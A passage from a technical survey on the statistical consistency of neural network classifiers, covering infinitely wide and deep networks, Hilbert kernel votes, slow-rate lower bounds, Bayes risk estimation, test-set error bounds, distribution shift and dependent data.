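The mistake comes from exchanging an average and a maximum. The proof covers the set of bad networks with finitely many neighbourhoods. For each neighbourhood, it needs to bound the average over x of the best accuracy that any network in the neighbourhood has at x. It only bounds the best average accuracy of a single network, which can be far smaller. For example, with 100 classifiers, each correct only on its own vertical strip of width 0.01, the best average accuracy is 1 per cent. But every point lies in some strip, so the average over points of the best accuracy is 100 per cent.

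In many classical problems this exchange is valid. If the parameters form a space with a distance, one can shrink a neighbourhood to a single parameter through a sequence of ever smaller balls, and the two quantities converge to the same limit. Abraham Wald's method for proving consistency usually relies on this argument. Ko and Huo adapt the method by putting networks of all sizes into one space and adding limit points to make it compact, using the Stone–Čech compactification. As they note, no distance describes the resulting space. The shrinking argument is therefore unavailable at the added points, where networks whose errors occupy ever thinner regions accumulate.

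Ko and Huo also remark that the proof uses only one property of the loss, that its minimiser makes no training errors, and that the conclusion holds for any other continuous loss with this property. This is false if the weight bound is loose enough to allow the connect-the-dots network. With h ≥ 1, that network has zero hinge loss, so it minimises the hinge loss and makes no training errors, yet its risk is one half. A correct proof must therefore use something specific to logistic loss.

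The theorem is unproved but could still be true, because the interpolating networks selected by minimising logistic loss might be good classifiers. The conference version keeps the theorem but drops the preprint's second result, on the convergence rates of interpolating networks that minimise logistic loss. It also repeats the claim that the classifiers are feasible to compute because they minimise a convex loss.

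That reasoning does not hold either, because the loss is not convex in the weights. For the network c max(ax, 0) and a single example, x = 1 with label 0, the weights (a, c) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give output 0 and loss log 2, about 0.69. At their midpoint (1, 1), the output is 1 and the loss is 1.31, but a convex function could not exceed log 2 there. The limit on the number of nonzero weights makes the search even harder. Ko and Huo say in the same paper that they do not consider how to obtain the classifier.

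The theorem covers d = 1, so one-dimensional data would be a good test of it. With η = 0.1 everywhere, about 1 per cent of the interval lies between neighbouring training points that both have the wrong label, 1. By the argument of Ji and colleagues, a consistent minimiser would have to predict 1 at both ends of nearly every such gap and 0 on almost all of its length. The class may have enough units for that. But logistic loss depends only on the outputs at the training points, so it is hard to see why minimising it would produce a dip between two points that the network already fits.

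## Infinitely wide and deep classifiers

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023), in *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, study fully connected networks trained by gradient descent as the width tends to infinity, then the depth, and then the sample size. In this idealised setting, gradient descent can fit every training label and still give a consistent classifier. Consistency depends on the activation function and the dimension of the data.

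### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes a very small step of size s on half the sum of squared errors. To first order, the output of any network at a point x then changes by

−s [K(x, X_1)(f(X_1) − Y_1) + ... + K(x, X_n)(f(X_n) − Y_n)],

where K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all the weights. This K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x.

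In a network of finite width, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that both effects vanish as the width grows, provided that the weights start as independent standard normal variables and each layer scales its sums by one over the square root of the width. K then tends to a fixed kernel that depends only on the activation and the depth. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit*, restate the result to say that K stays at this limit up to any fixed training time.

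An infinitely wide network is thus in the lazy regime throughout training, and its outputs follow a linear equation. Training to convergence gives the interpolating kernel regression of the previous section, with K as the kernel, plus a term from the network's random initial output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues omit this term, which is equivalent to averaging the outputs of infinitely many independently initialized networks.

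### What depth does to the kernel

Take inputs of length 1, and let z be the inner product of two of them, which equals 1 when they coincide. Scale the activation φ so that E φ(Z)² = 1 for a standard normal Z, and define

q(z) = E φ(U) φ(V),

where U and V are standard normal with correlation z. If two inputs have correlation z in one layer of an infinitely wide network, they have correlation q(z) in the next. Let q_L be the result of applying q L times. The kernel of a network with L hidden layers and no constant terms follows from

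K_0(z) = z and K_L(z) = q_L(z) + K_(L−1)(z) q′(q_(L−1)(z)).

Three averages determine the infinite-depth limit: A = E φ(Z), A′ = E φ′(Z) and B′ = E φ′(Z)². They determine how q behaves at both ends of the interval, because q(0) = A², q′(0) = (A′)² and q′(1) = B′.

| Condition | Limiting classifier | Example activations |
|---|---|---|
| A ≠ 0 | Majority vote of the whole sample | Rectifier, logistic function |
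| A = 0, A′ = 0 | One-nearest-neighbour | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| A = 0, A′ ≠ 0 | Vote with weights that are infinite at distance zero | Hyperbolic tangent, sine, certain cubics |

If A ≠ 0, the correlation between any two different inputs tends to the same positive constant, so the kernel no longer distinguishes near points from far ones. The rectifier falls into this class because the average of max(Z, 0) is about 0.4. For rectifiers, K_L/(L + 1) tends to 1/4 for every pair of different inputs and equals 1 for identical ones. With labels −1 and 1, kernel regression then gives

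(Y_1 + ... + Y_n)/(n + 3)

at every new point. The network fits all its training labels and everywhere else predicts the more common one. If a third of the inputs have label 1 and there is no noise, its error probability tends to 1/3, although L* = 0. ReLU networks are therefore not consistent in this limit.

The majority-vote result has two qualifications. When B′ < 1, the proof needs a ridge penalty that tends to zero after the depth goes to infinity. When B′ = 1, as for rectifiers, Radhakrishnan and colleagues obtain the result only for the activations that earlier papers analysed, and leave open whether others behave differently. Adding suitable constant terms to the units also moves the hyperbolic tangent from the last row of the table to the first.

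If A and A′ are both zero, the kernel falls off so fast with depth that only the closest training point affects the prediction. For φ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, each layer squares the correlation. If the two nearest training points have inner products 0.90 and 0.89 with the test point, the first has about 90,000 times the weight of the second after ten layers. The limit is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which is inconsistent when labels are noisy.

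### How repeated layers create a singularity

In the remaining case, A = 0 and A′ ≠ 0, every correlation below 1 still tends to zero, but eventually all of them shrink by the same factor per layer, so their ratios settle. The paper's example for d = 2 is

φ(x) = (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12, for which q(z) = (z³ + z)/2.

Applying q twelve times to 0.90 and 0.99 gives about 0.0014 and 0.0147. The second number is 10.7 times the first, and each further layer halves both, so the ratio stays the same. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − z), so the pair at z = 0.99 has a tenth of the squared distance of the pair at z = 0.90. Its weight is about ten times as large, so the limiting kernel behaves like one over the squared distance.

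The slopes of q explain the exponent. Near z = 1, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − z by about B′, so a pair of close inputs needs about log(1/(1 − z))/log B′ layers to drift apart. Only then does its correlation begin to shrink by the factor (A′)² per layer. The closer the pair, the later the shrinking starts, and the more weight it retains. Theorem 1 of the paper states that K_L, divided by (A′)^(2L) (L + 1), tends to

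R(|x − x′|) / |x − x′|^α, with α = −2 log((A′)²) / log B′,

where R is bounded and stays away from zero at small distances. In the example (A′)² = 1/2 and B′ = 2, so α = 2.

One more step turns kernel regression into a vote. In the example, the matrix of kernel values between training points has diagonal entries 2^(L+1) − 1, while the others shrink roughly like L/2^L. Belkin (2022), in *Neural networks, wide and deep, singular kernels and Bayes optimality*, sums this up by writing the matrix as infinity times the identity plus a finite remainder. Its inverse then only rescales the labels, and the classifier predicts the sign of

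Y_1 K(x, X_1) + ... + Y_n K(x, X_n).

### Why a vote with infinite weights can converge

The vote fits every label because a training point has infinite weight at its own location. Such methods are older than the theory of wide networks. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*, studied the weighted mean of the responses with weights 1/|x − X_i|^d, where d is the input dimension. This estimate has no smoothing parameter, and they proved that it converges in probability to the regression function whenever X has a density and Y is bounded.

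The exponent d stops any one neighbour from dominating. Around a typical new point x, the ball that reaches the i-th nearest training point contains about i/n of the distribution. The ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so that power grows in proportion to i, and the i-th neighbour has weight proportional to 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n is about ln n, which grows without bound. With 10,000 examples and typical distances, the nearest neighbour has about 10 per cent of the total weight and the farthest 5,000 points together have about 7 per cent. Both shares tend to zero as n grows, as the last two of Stone's conditions require. The estimate therefore averages over more points, and these points lie closer to x.

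Other exponents upset this balance. With exponent 2d, the weights fall like 1/i² and their sum converges, so the nearest neighbour keeps about 61 per cent of the weight however large the sample is. With exponent d/2, the weights fall like 1/√i, and the farthest half of the sample keeps about 29 per cent of the weight.

Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, studied how the choice of exponent affects overfitting. They assume that the density is continuous almost everywhere, that the correct label is constant near almost every x, and that noise flips each label with probability p. If the exponent is above d, overfitting is tempered: the vote disagrees with the correct label on a share of inputs that is at most about p, up to logarithmic factors. If it is below d, some distributions give a constant share of wrong predictions even as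 p tends to zero, which they call catastrophic overfitting. In their simulation with one-dimensional inputs and 2,000 examples, a tenth of the data had the label −1. For exponents below 1, the error quickly reached 0.1 because the vote went to the majority everywhere. For exponents above 1, it rose gradually with the noise. It is therefore safer to overestimate the dimension than to underestimate it.

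Convergence is very slow even with the right exponent. Mitra and Sire (2021) proved in *AI without networks* that, under broad conditions, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the regression function at x is asymptotically σ²(x)/ln n, where σ²(x) is the variance of Y at x. The formula does not depend on the dimension. For labels with η = 0.1 the variance is 0.09, so the formula gives an error of about 0.0065 at a million examples. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take more than 10^39 examples.

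Classification is easier, since the vote only has to favour the correct class. In the same example, the classifier errs where a mislabelled training point is close enough to outweigh all the others. A rough calculation gives an excess error probability of about 0.1/ln n, or 0.007 at a million examples, compared with 0.08 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Mitra and Sire's general bound, about 2σ(x)/√(ln n), is much looser and gives 0.16.

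Devroye and co-workers also showed that the Hilbert estimate does not converge strongly. At a fixed x, there is a probability of order 1/(n ln n) that the n-th training point lands close enough to outweigh all earlier points combined. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so with probability one this happens infinitely often, and each time the estimate jumps towards that point's noisy response.

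### The distributions and activations the theorem covers

The consistency theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues requires A = 0, A′ ≠ 0 and

−log((A′)²) / log B′ = d/2,

which makes α equal to d. The inputs have d + 1 coordinates, none negative, and length 1, so they lie on a d-dimensional piece of a sphere, and X must have a density on that piece. The posterior can be any measurable function. At almost every x where the density is positive, the predicted label then converges in probability to the Bayes classifier's, which makes the classifier weakly consistent.

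The proof transfers the Hilbert estimate to the sphere. An earlier version of the paper, *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022), does this with a stereographic projection onto R^d, which changes the weights only by bounded factors. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) extends the 1998 theorem to complete, connected and smooth curved spaces in general.

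The restriction to a sphere is mild. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest rescaling each coordinate to [0, 1] and then dividing by the length, but this discards the length, so (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) become the same input. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 before dividing keeps them distinct. If a fixed S-shaped curve first maps each coordinate into (0, 1), the theorem covers every distribution with a density on R^d.

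The need for a density is a real limit, and it keeps the theorem short of universal consistency. It excludes categorical inputs, and data on a surface of lower dimension need a different activation. For d ≥ 2, the paper gives a cubic for each dimension,

φ(x) = 2^(−d/4) (x³ − 3x)/√6 + √(1 − 2^(1 − d/2)) (x² − 1)/√2 + 2^(−d/4) x.

For d = 10 its coefficients are about 0.18, 0.97 and 0.18, so it is close to (x² − 1)/√2, the activation that leads to the nearest-neighbour rule. A scaled sine, sin(ax), also works if a² is about 2.68 for d = 2 and 6.14 for d = 3. With a = 1 the exponent α is about 1.2, which is too large for d = 1 and too small for any higher dimension. The hyperbolic tangent also has an exponent near 1, so no common activation is consistent beyond data on a circle.

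Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested their activations in kernels of finite depth, choosing among them by grid search. On 90 small classification tasks and three larger ones with few features, these kernels outperformed rectifier networks, rectifier kernels and 179 other classifiers. The tests support using these activations in practice at finite depth, where the consistency theorem does not apply.

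### Good for classification, harmful for regression

The diagonal entries that turn regression into a vote also drive its output to zero. In the example with d = 2, when the network has 20 layers, a training point whose inner product with x is 0.9 contributes only about 10^(−10) times its label to the output at x. As the depth goes to infinity, the network returns Y_i at each training point and 0 everywhere else. Its excess risk as a regression estimate is then E m(X)², the same as always predicting 0. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, which still gives the result of the vote however small the output becomes. Earlier work dismissed very deep networks because of their regression error.

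The Hilbert estimate uses a singular kernel and is consistent for regression, so the singularity alone does not prevent consistency. This estimate divides the weighted sum of responses by the total weight, whereas kernel regression in effect divides it by K(x, x), which is vastly larger.

### What remains open for finite networks

The theorem takes width and depth to infinity before the sample size, so the network is infinitely wide and deep at every sample size. For any one distribution with a density, some schedule for increasing width and depth with the sample size should keep finite networks close enough to the limit to be consistent, provided their random initial output is removed. The theorem does not give this schedule or show that a single schedule works for all distributions.

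A few estimates indicate that the obstacle to building such networks is their width rather than their depth. For d = 2 and a million evenly spread examples, the nearest training point has 1 − z of about 2.5 × 10^(−7), and the cubic activation needs about 22 layers to separate it from x. After 20 layers, however, two inputs that started with correlation 0.9 have correlation 5 × 10^(−6), and a layer of m units reproduces this correlation with a random error of about 1/√m. The width would have to exceed 10^10 for the correlation to be larger than the error.

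A more serious problem is that the theory leaves out the network's initial output. In a single network, this output has standard deviation 1 at every x, and training corrects it only very near the training points. Where the vote contributes 10^(−10), a single network would classify by the sign of its random initial output. To avoid this, one would have to subtract the initial output or average around 10^20 networks.

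When the depth stays fixed as the sample grows, the kernel has no singularity, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a proof that interpolation with such kernels is not universally consistent. They leave open whether such interpolation is consistent for a narrower class of distributions, and whether finite interpolating networks can be consistent. Ko and Huo claim to answer the second question for an exact minimiser of the logistic loss, but their proof has a gap.

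Later work has filled in parts of the picture around the theorem:

- According to Barzilai and colleagues, Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, also use the link between wide networks and singular votes to prove consistency.
- St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that infinitely wide rectifier networks avoid a trivial output if depth and stopping time grow suitably with the sample. Their result holds for arbitrary data on a sphere, including discrete data, but it concerns the stability of the output and not its risk. They also note that the kernel becomes highly random when depth is large relative to width.
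- *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which wide networks stay in the lazy regime with classification losses. The consistency theorem relies on squared loss. Logistic loss keeps falling as the outputs grow once a network fits every label, so the weights need not stay near their starting values.

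## What the guarantee leaves out

No consistency theorem for network estimators bounds the excess risk at a given sample size. No sharper proof could give a useful bound for all distributions, because for any learning method and sample size, there is some distribution on which the method's error is close to that of random guessing.

### A bad distribution for every sample size

Let X be uniform on K points, and fix a label for each point in advance by tossing a fair coin. Y is then a function of X, so L* = 0. If a new X is among the n training inputs, a rule can look up its label. If it isn't, its label is a coin toss unrelated to anything in the data, and any prediction is wrong with probability 1/2. The new X differs from all n training inputs with probability (1 − 1/K)^n. Averaged over the labellings, the expected error is therefore at least

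½ (1 − 1/K)^n.

With K = 50n this is at least 0.49 for every n, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 0.49 or more. Devroye (1982) proved the theorem in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, and the short proof comes from the textbook by Devroye and colleagues. The theorem holds however the rule works, so it covers networks of any size and any training procedure, including those with random starting weights.

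Any given rule does badly on nearly all labellings. With n = 10,000 and K = 500,000, the sample leaves out about 490,000 points. Whatever the rule predicts at those points, its error rate over all points is between 0.487 and 0.493 for more than 99.9 per cent of the labellings. A rule that predicts 0 at every unseen point makes no errors when all labels are 0, but such favourable labellings are a tiny minority.

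Mild restrictions on the distribution don't remove this bound. It still holds if X is uniform on [0, 1] and the interval is divided into K equal cells, each with one label. Adding steep smooth ramps between the cells makes η infinitely differentiable and barely changes the bound. Requiring the region with label 1 to be convex doesn't help either. If the K points lie on a circle, the smallest convex set containing the centre and all the points labelled 1 contains no other point of the circle, so every one of the 2^K labellings comes from a convex region. Rates of convergence need quantitative assumptions on η, such as a known bound on its slope. Devroye and colleagues add that training data cannot reveal whether an assumption like the smoothness of η is true.

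All this is compatible with universal consistency because the bad distribution depends on n. If K stays at 500,000 as the sample grows, a rule that memorises labels and guesses at unseen points has an expected error of 0.49 at 10,000 examples, 0.18 at 500,000 and 0.00002 at 5 million. For the error to be 0.49 at 5 million examples, the distribution needs 250 million points.

### Slow convergence on a single distribution

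For each fixed K, the memorising rule's error therefore falls exponentially fast in n. Antos and Lugosi point out that a lower bound that uses a different bad distribution for each n doesn't describe how the error falls on any one distribution. Some classes of infinite VC dimension even have a sequence of classifiers whose error falls exponentially for every distribution and target. This raises the question of whether some rule has excess risk at most c/n on every distribution, where the constant c depends on the distribution.

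The slow-rate theorem in the textbook rules this out. Let a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ ... be positive numbers that tend to zero, with a_1 at most 1/16. For every sequence of classification rules there is a distribution with L* = 0 such that

E L_n ≥ a_n for every n.

The numbers a_n can fall as slowly as one likes. For example, a_n = 1/(16(1 + log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ n))) meets the conditions. With this choice, for any way of building and training networks, there is a distribution on which the expected error is still above 0.031 after a billion examples and above 0.020 after 10^99.

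In the proof, X takes infinitely many values 1, 2, 3, ... with decreasing probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3, ..., and a coin toss again fixes each label. Choose the probabilities so that, for every n, the points after the n-th have a total probability of at least 8a_n and at least 32 n p_(n+1). A sample of size n shows the labels of at most n points. The first n points are the most probable, so the unseen points have at least the total probability of those after the n-th. The rule errs on about half of this, which is at least 4a_n.

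The requirement involving p_(n+1) prevents any single unseen point from having much weight, so the total weight of the misclassified unseen points cannot fluctuate much. The probability that the error is below 2a_n is then at most e^(−2n), and these probabilities sum to less than 0.16 over all n. So with probability at least 0.84, the error is at least 2a_n at every sample size simultaneously. This probability is also at least 0.84 for some fixed labelling, and E L_n is then at least 0.84 × 2a_n, which exceeds a_n.

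Devroye showed in 1982 that for any rule and any sequence tending to zero, some fixed distribution makes the excess risk exceed the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. This still allowed a rule to do well at most sample sizes. The later theorem rules this out by covering every n.

A universally consistent rule still converges on the slow distribution, but consistency does not guarantee any rate. The distribution in the theorem is chosen after the rule and the numbers a_n are fixed. For network estimators, the slow convergence can come from the approximation error. The distribution-free bounds for least-squares networks limit only the estimation error, and they are vacuous at ordinary sample sizes.

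The theorem also implies that no consistent rule is best. For any rule, it gives a distribution on which that rule's error falls slowly. A second rule can predict with that distribution's labelling until a training example contradicts it, then switch to a k-nearest-neighbour vote with a suitable k. The second rule is universally consistent, because either some example eventually contradicts the labelling or the labelling is correct with probability one. On the slow distribution it makes no errors, so it is more accurate than the first rule at every sample size.

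### The unknown Bayes risk

Suppose a network makes errors on 10 per cent of new cases. If L* is 9 per cent, more data will hardly help, and the effort should go into better measurements. If L* is zero, almost all of the error is avoidable. No estimate can reliably tell these situations apart. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every n, every estimate L̂ computed from the sample and every ε > 0, there is a distribution with

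E|L̂ − L*| ≥ ¼ − ε.

Let X be uniform on m points. In one version of the problem, Y is a fresh fair coin toss every time, so L* = ½. In the other, a separate coin toss for each point fixes its label in advance, so L* = 0. A sample can distinguish the two versions only if it contains the same input twice. With 10,000 examples and m = 5 billion, the chance of any repeat is about 1 per cent. Without a repeat, the sample consists of different points with random labels in both versions, so L̂ has the same distribution in both. The distances from L̂ to ½ and to 0 add up to at least ½, so in at least one version the average distance from L̂ to L* is about ¼ or more.

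If the inputs in a sample are all distinct, some function of the input matches every label, so the sample is compatible with L* = 0. Without assumptions about η, such a sample can therefore give an upper bound on L* but never a positive lower bound. Only repeated inputs with conflicting labels are direct evidence of noise.

One can estimate L* by training a strongly consistent rule and measuring its error on separate data. With probability one the estimate tends to L*, but by the slow-rate theorem it can do so arbitrarily slowly. It also cannot be used to judge how close the rule's error L_n is to L*, since the same number estimates both.

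Regression has the same difficulty. The smallest possible mean squared error measures how well a set of explanatory variables can predict the response. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) report in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* that no estimate of this error converges rapidly for all distributions. They study two estimators for the case where the regression function is Lipschitz.

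Nobody knows the true Bayes risk for real data, so it's hard even to compare estimators of it. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that most earlier comparisons used synthetic data with known distributions.

### What a test set measures

The network's own error is much easier to estimate. Keep m labelled cases out of training and count the share L̂ that the finished network gets wrong. Given the training data, the test cases are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality yields

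P{|L̂ − L_n| > ε} ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

For m = 10,000 the right-hand side is 0.05 at ε = 0.0136, so with probability at least 95 per cent the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network, the training procedure or the distribution. For a network with a small error, Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound because it takes the variance into account. If the true error is 2 per cent, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points.

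If the measured error is 10 per cent, L_n is between 8.6 and 11.4 per cent at this confidence level. Since L* is never above L_n, it lies between 0 and 11.4 per cent, and a larger test set would change only the upper limit.

The margin widens if the test set is also used to choose the network. For N candidates fixed before a test on m cases, the probability that any of the N measured errors is off by more than ε is at most 2N exp(−2mε²). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 test cases, the 95 per cent margin is 2.3 points. Because the margin depends on N only through its logarithm, comparing many networks widens it only slightly, as long as nobody designs new candidates in response to earlier scores.

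The test cases must be drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will operate, and the loss must be bounded. In regression with unbounded responses, a single extreme case can dominate the test average or the training average.

### Rare regions and single points

The excess risk is an average over X. A region with probability one in a million adds at most one millionth to the error probability, even if the network is wrong on every input there. A service that makes a billion predictions would then make about 1,000 errors in that region. A test set of 10,000 cases has about a 1 per cent chance of containing any input from it.

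Consistency covers a rare region in the limit, because the average excess error inside the region is at most the total excess risk divided by the region's probability. But if that probability is one in a million, the total excess risk must fall below 10^(−7) to guarantee an excess error of at most 10 percentage points inside the region. Testing the region directly is far more practical, since 1,000 cases drawn from it are enough to estimate the network's error there to within about 4 percentage points.

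A region with probability one in a million can matter far more under squared loss than under classification error, since predictions that are off by 1,000 throughout it add 1 to the mean squared error. But no loss constrains the predictions in a region of probability zero.

Convergence on average is also weaker than convergence at individual points. Let X be uniform on [0, 1] and η = 0 everywhere, and write η_n for the estimate after n examples. Three kinds of convergence are worth separating:

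- **Average:** E|η_n(X) − η(X)| tends to zero.
- **Pointwise:** η_n(x) tends to η(x) at every x outside a set of probability zero.
- **Uniform:** the largest difference between η_n and η over all x tends to zero.

Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], the true regression function is 0, and the estimate η_n is 1 for 0 < x < 1/n and 0 elsewhere. The average error is 1/n. The estimate also converges pointwise, because η_n(x) = 0 for each x > 0 once n exceeds 1/x. But the largest error is 1 at every sample size.

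Now suppose the interval where η_n is wrong moves as n grows. For n from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, [0, 1) is divided into 2^k equal pieces, and η_n is wrongly set to 1 on the piece numbered n − 2^k, counting from zero. The average error is 2^(−k), which tends to zero. But every x lies in the wrong piece once for each k, so the prediction at x never converges. A patient whose record is x would get the wrong diagnosis once between 1,024 and 2,047 examples, once between 2,048 and 4,095, and so on. The endless jumps of the Hilbert estimate are a random version of this defect.

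Universal consistency means convergence on average. Continuous networks cannot converge uniformly to η if η jumps inside the region where X lies, as in the middle-third example.

A consistent classifier can still be vulnerable to someone who chooses inputs to cause errors. An interpolating network with a narrow spike at each training point can be consistent, but if 1,000 of its 10,000 training examples have wrong labels, it repeats those labels at 1,000 points. Anyone who knows the training data can find those points.

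### A change of distribution

The limit L* is defined for the distribution that produced the sample. The simplest change to that distribution, called covariate shift, alters the distribution of X but keeps η the same. If no region becomes more than B times as probable, the excess risk grows by at most a factor of B. For example, a network that is wrong on every input in the one-in-a-million region, where the labels have no noise, has an excess risk of one millionth from that region. If the region comes to account for a tenth of the new inputs, B is at least 100,000 and that excess risk rises to 0.1.

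More generally, a consistent classifier trained on samples from the old distribution remains consistent under the new one if every region of probability zero under the old distribution still has probability zero. Convergence can be much slower, however. The guarantee no longer holds if the new inputs fall where the old ones never did. Let X be uniform on [0, 1] during training with η(x) = x, and suppose a network with one rectifier has learned f(x) = max(x, 0) exactly. Later inputs are uniform on [1, 2], where η(x) = 2 − x. The network predicts 1 on the whole interval and errs half the time, while the Bayes risk there is 1/4. More data from [0, 1] would not have helped. The guarantee also fails if η itself changes, for example when fraudsters alter their methods.

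Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked which sequences of inputs permit learning, without assuming independence or a fixed distribution. The labels have no noise, so Y_t = f*(X_t) for an unknown function f*. The learner sees the first n labelled examples and then predicts all later labels. It succeeds if, for every f*, its long-run average loss tends to zero as n grows. For bounded losses, this is possible exactly when, for every sequence of regions that shrinks to the empty set, the expected long-run share of inputs in those regions shrinks to zero.

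The condition can hold even when the input distribution keeps drifting. If the X_t are independent points in [0, 1] whose density changes over time but never exceeds 10, the long-run share of inputs in any region is at most ten times the region's length. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... fails the condition because every new input lies outside the range of the sample, so the long-run share of inputs beyond k is 1 for every k.

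For inputs in R^d, however, no single rule that freezes its predictor after training, as a network with fixed weights does, succeeds on all the sequences that permit learning. Hanneke constructs a rule that succeeds by continuing to update on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, and remarks that few common methods do this. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, there is also no consistent statistical test that can decide from the data whether a sequence permits learning.

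### Dependent data

Successive weather records or share prices depend on one another even when their distribution does not change. For such data, two standard assumptions, stationarity and ergodicity, replace independence. A process is stationary if a shift in time leaves the joint distribution of every stretch of observations unchanged. A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability one, long-run averages along a single sequence equal the true expected values.

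Universal consistency depends on independent data, or on some limit on their dependence, as well as on the choice of method. Nobel (1999), in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes*, proved that no procedure gives weakly consistent regression estimates for every stationary ergodic process of pairs (X, Y), even when both variables lie in [0, 1]. The same holds for classification with two labels, although the training error of any fixed classifier converges to its true error when the data are stationary and ergodic.

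Dependence between observations can leave a large sample with few distinct examples. Suppose that at each time step a process draws a fresh pair (X, Y) with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise repeats the last one. A sample of 10,000 then contains about eleven distinct examples. A schedule of √n hidden units gives the network 100 units, enough to fit any noise in those examples. For this process, a large enough n makes up for the repetition. But by Nobel's theorem, every procedure fails to be consistent for some ergodic process.

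Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2007), in *Learning from dependent observations*, trace the problem to the speed at which averages converge. They study support vector machines, which minimise a convex training loss plus a penalty with weight λ_n. For every process whose event frequencies converge to constants, they show that some sequence λ_n tending to zero makes the method consistent. This sequence depends on the process, and by Nobel's theorem no sequence works for all of them. The learner also cannot find a suitable sequence from the data. The penalty weight must shrink more slowly than the averages converge, and averages of ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly.

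The learner can fix the schedule λ_n in advance if the dependence between observations fades at a known kind of rate. Steinwart and colleagues obtain consistency with such a schedule under a form of α-mixing, and the process need not be stationary. Their condition is that the largest difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) falls like a power of k, where A is any event concerning the observations up to some time and B is any event concerning those at least k steps later. They remark that similar arguments would extend the results for processes with convergent frequencies to other methods that minimise a training loss over classes of controllable complexity. This is a plausible route to sieves of networks, but they don't carry it out. The theorem of Kohler and colleagues for dependent data covers trained networks, but it assumes a smooth regression function, so it is not universal.

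Other positive results keep the ergodic process and give up something else:

- *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) limits the slope of the regression function. Its algorithm needs no mixing condition, at the price that no convergence rate can be assured.
- Morvai, Kulkarni and Nobel (1999), in *Regression Estimation from an Individual Stable Sequence*, drop probability altogether and treat one fixed sequence with stable long-run averages. Their simple scheme is consistent in mean square under further restrictions on the sequence.
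- Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (1996), in *Nonparametric Inference for Ergodic, Stationary Time Series*, estimate only the conditional probability of the next observation given the infinite past. They use ever longer finite stretches of that past, and the estimate converges with probability one.

Learning is easier if the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction and is judged only on its average loss over time. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (Hanneke, 2022) gives a rule for this setting with a bounded loss. If the inputs are stationary, the rule's long-run average loss is, with probability one, no higher than that of any fixed function f_0, even if the responses are arbitrary and the process is not ergodic. This doesn't contradict Nobel, who requires the estimated function itself to converge to the regression function.

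The rule uses an infinite list of functions that come arbitrarily close to every possible f_0. It works in blocks of growing length, using the first j functions in the block of length j. In each round it picks one of them at random, favouring those with the smallest loss so far in the block. After n rounds its average loss exceeds that of the best among roughly the first n^(1/4) functions by at most 19 √(ln n)/n^(1/4), plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. For losses between 0 and 1, this bound is 2.2 at a million rounds, which guarantees nothing. It falls to 0.1 only after about a trillion rounds, when the comparison covers about 1,000 functions.

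Online learning is also possible on some non-stationary inputs. *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2022) notes a significant gap between Hanneke's condition and the processes on which noise-free online learning is possible. In *Universal Online Learning* (2022), Blanchard found a variant of the nearest-neighbour rule that, for bounded losses without noise, succeeds on every process where some rule succeeds, and showed that the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour rule does not. With unbounded losses, universal online learning is possible only if the process visits finitely many different inputs, in which case memorising the answers is enough.

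## Rates when the target is assumed to be regular

The slow-rate theorem shows that no method can guarantee a convergence rate for all distributions. A guaranteed rate therefore requires an assumption on the distribution, which usually restricts the target m in regression and the posterior η in classification. The minimax rate under such an assumption is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce the worst-case error over the distributions that satisfy it.

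### Smooth targets

A target has smoothness 1 if its slope is bounded, and smoothness 2 if the slope also changes at a bounded rate. In general, write β = q + s with q a whole number and 0 < s ≤ 1. A β-smooth target has partial derivatives of order q, and their values at two points x and z differ by at most C|x − z|^s, for a fixed constant C. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the minimax squared error over these targets falls as

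n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

For β ≤ 1, an estimate that divides the unit cube into cells of side h and predicts the average response in each cell can reach this rate. Within a cell the target varies by order h^β, which adds about h^(2β) to the squared error. A cell contains about nh^d examples, so noise adds about 1/(nh^d). The two terms are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β + d)). For β = 1, d = 10 and a million examples, h is about 0.32. There are then 100,000 cells with about ten examples each, and both terms are 0.1.

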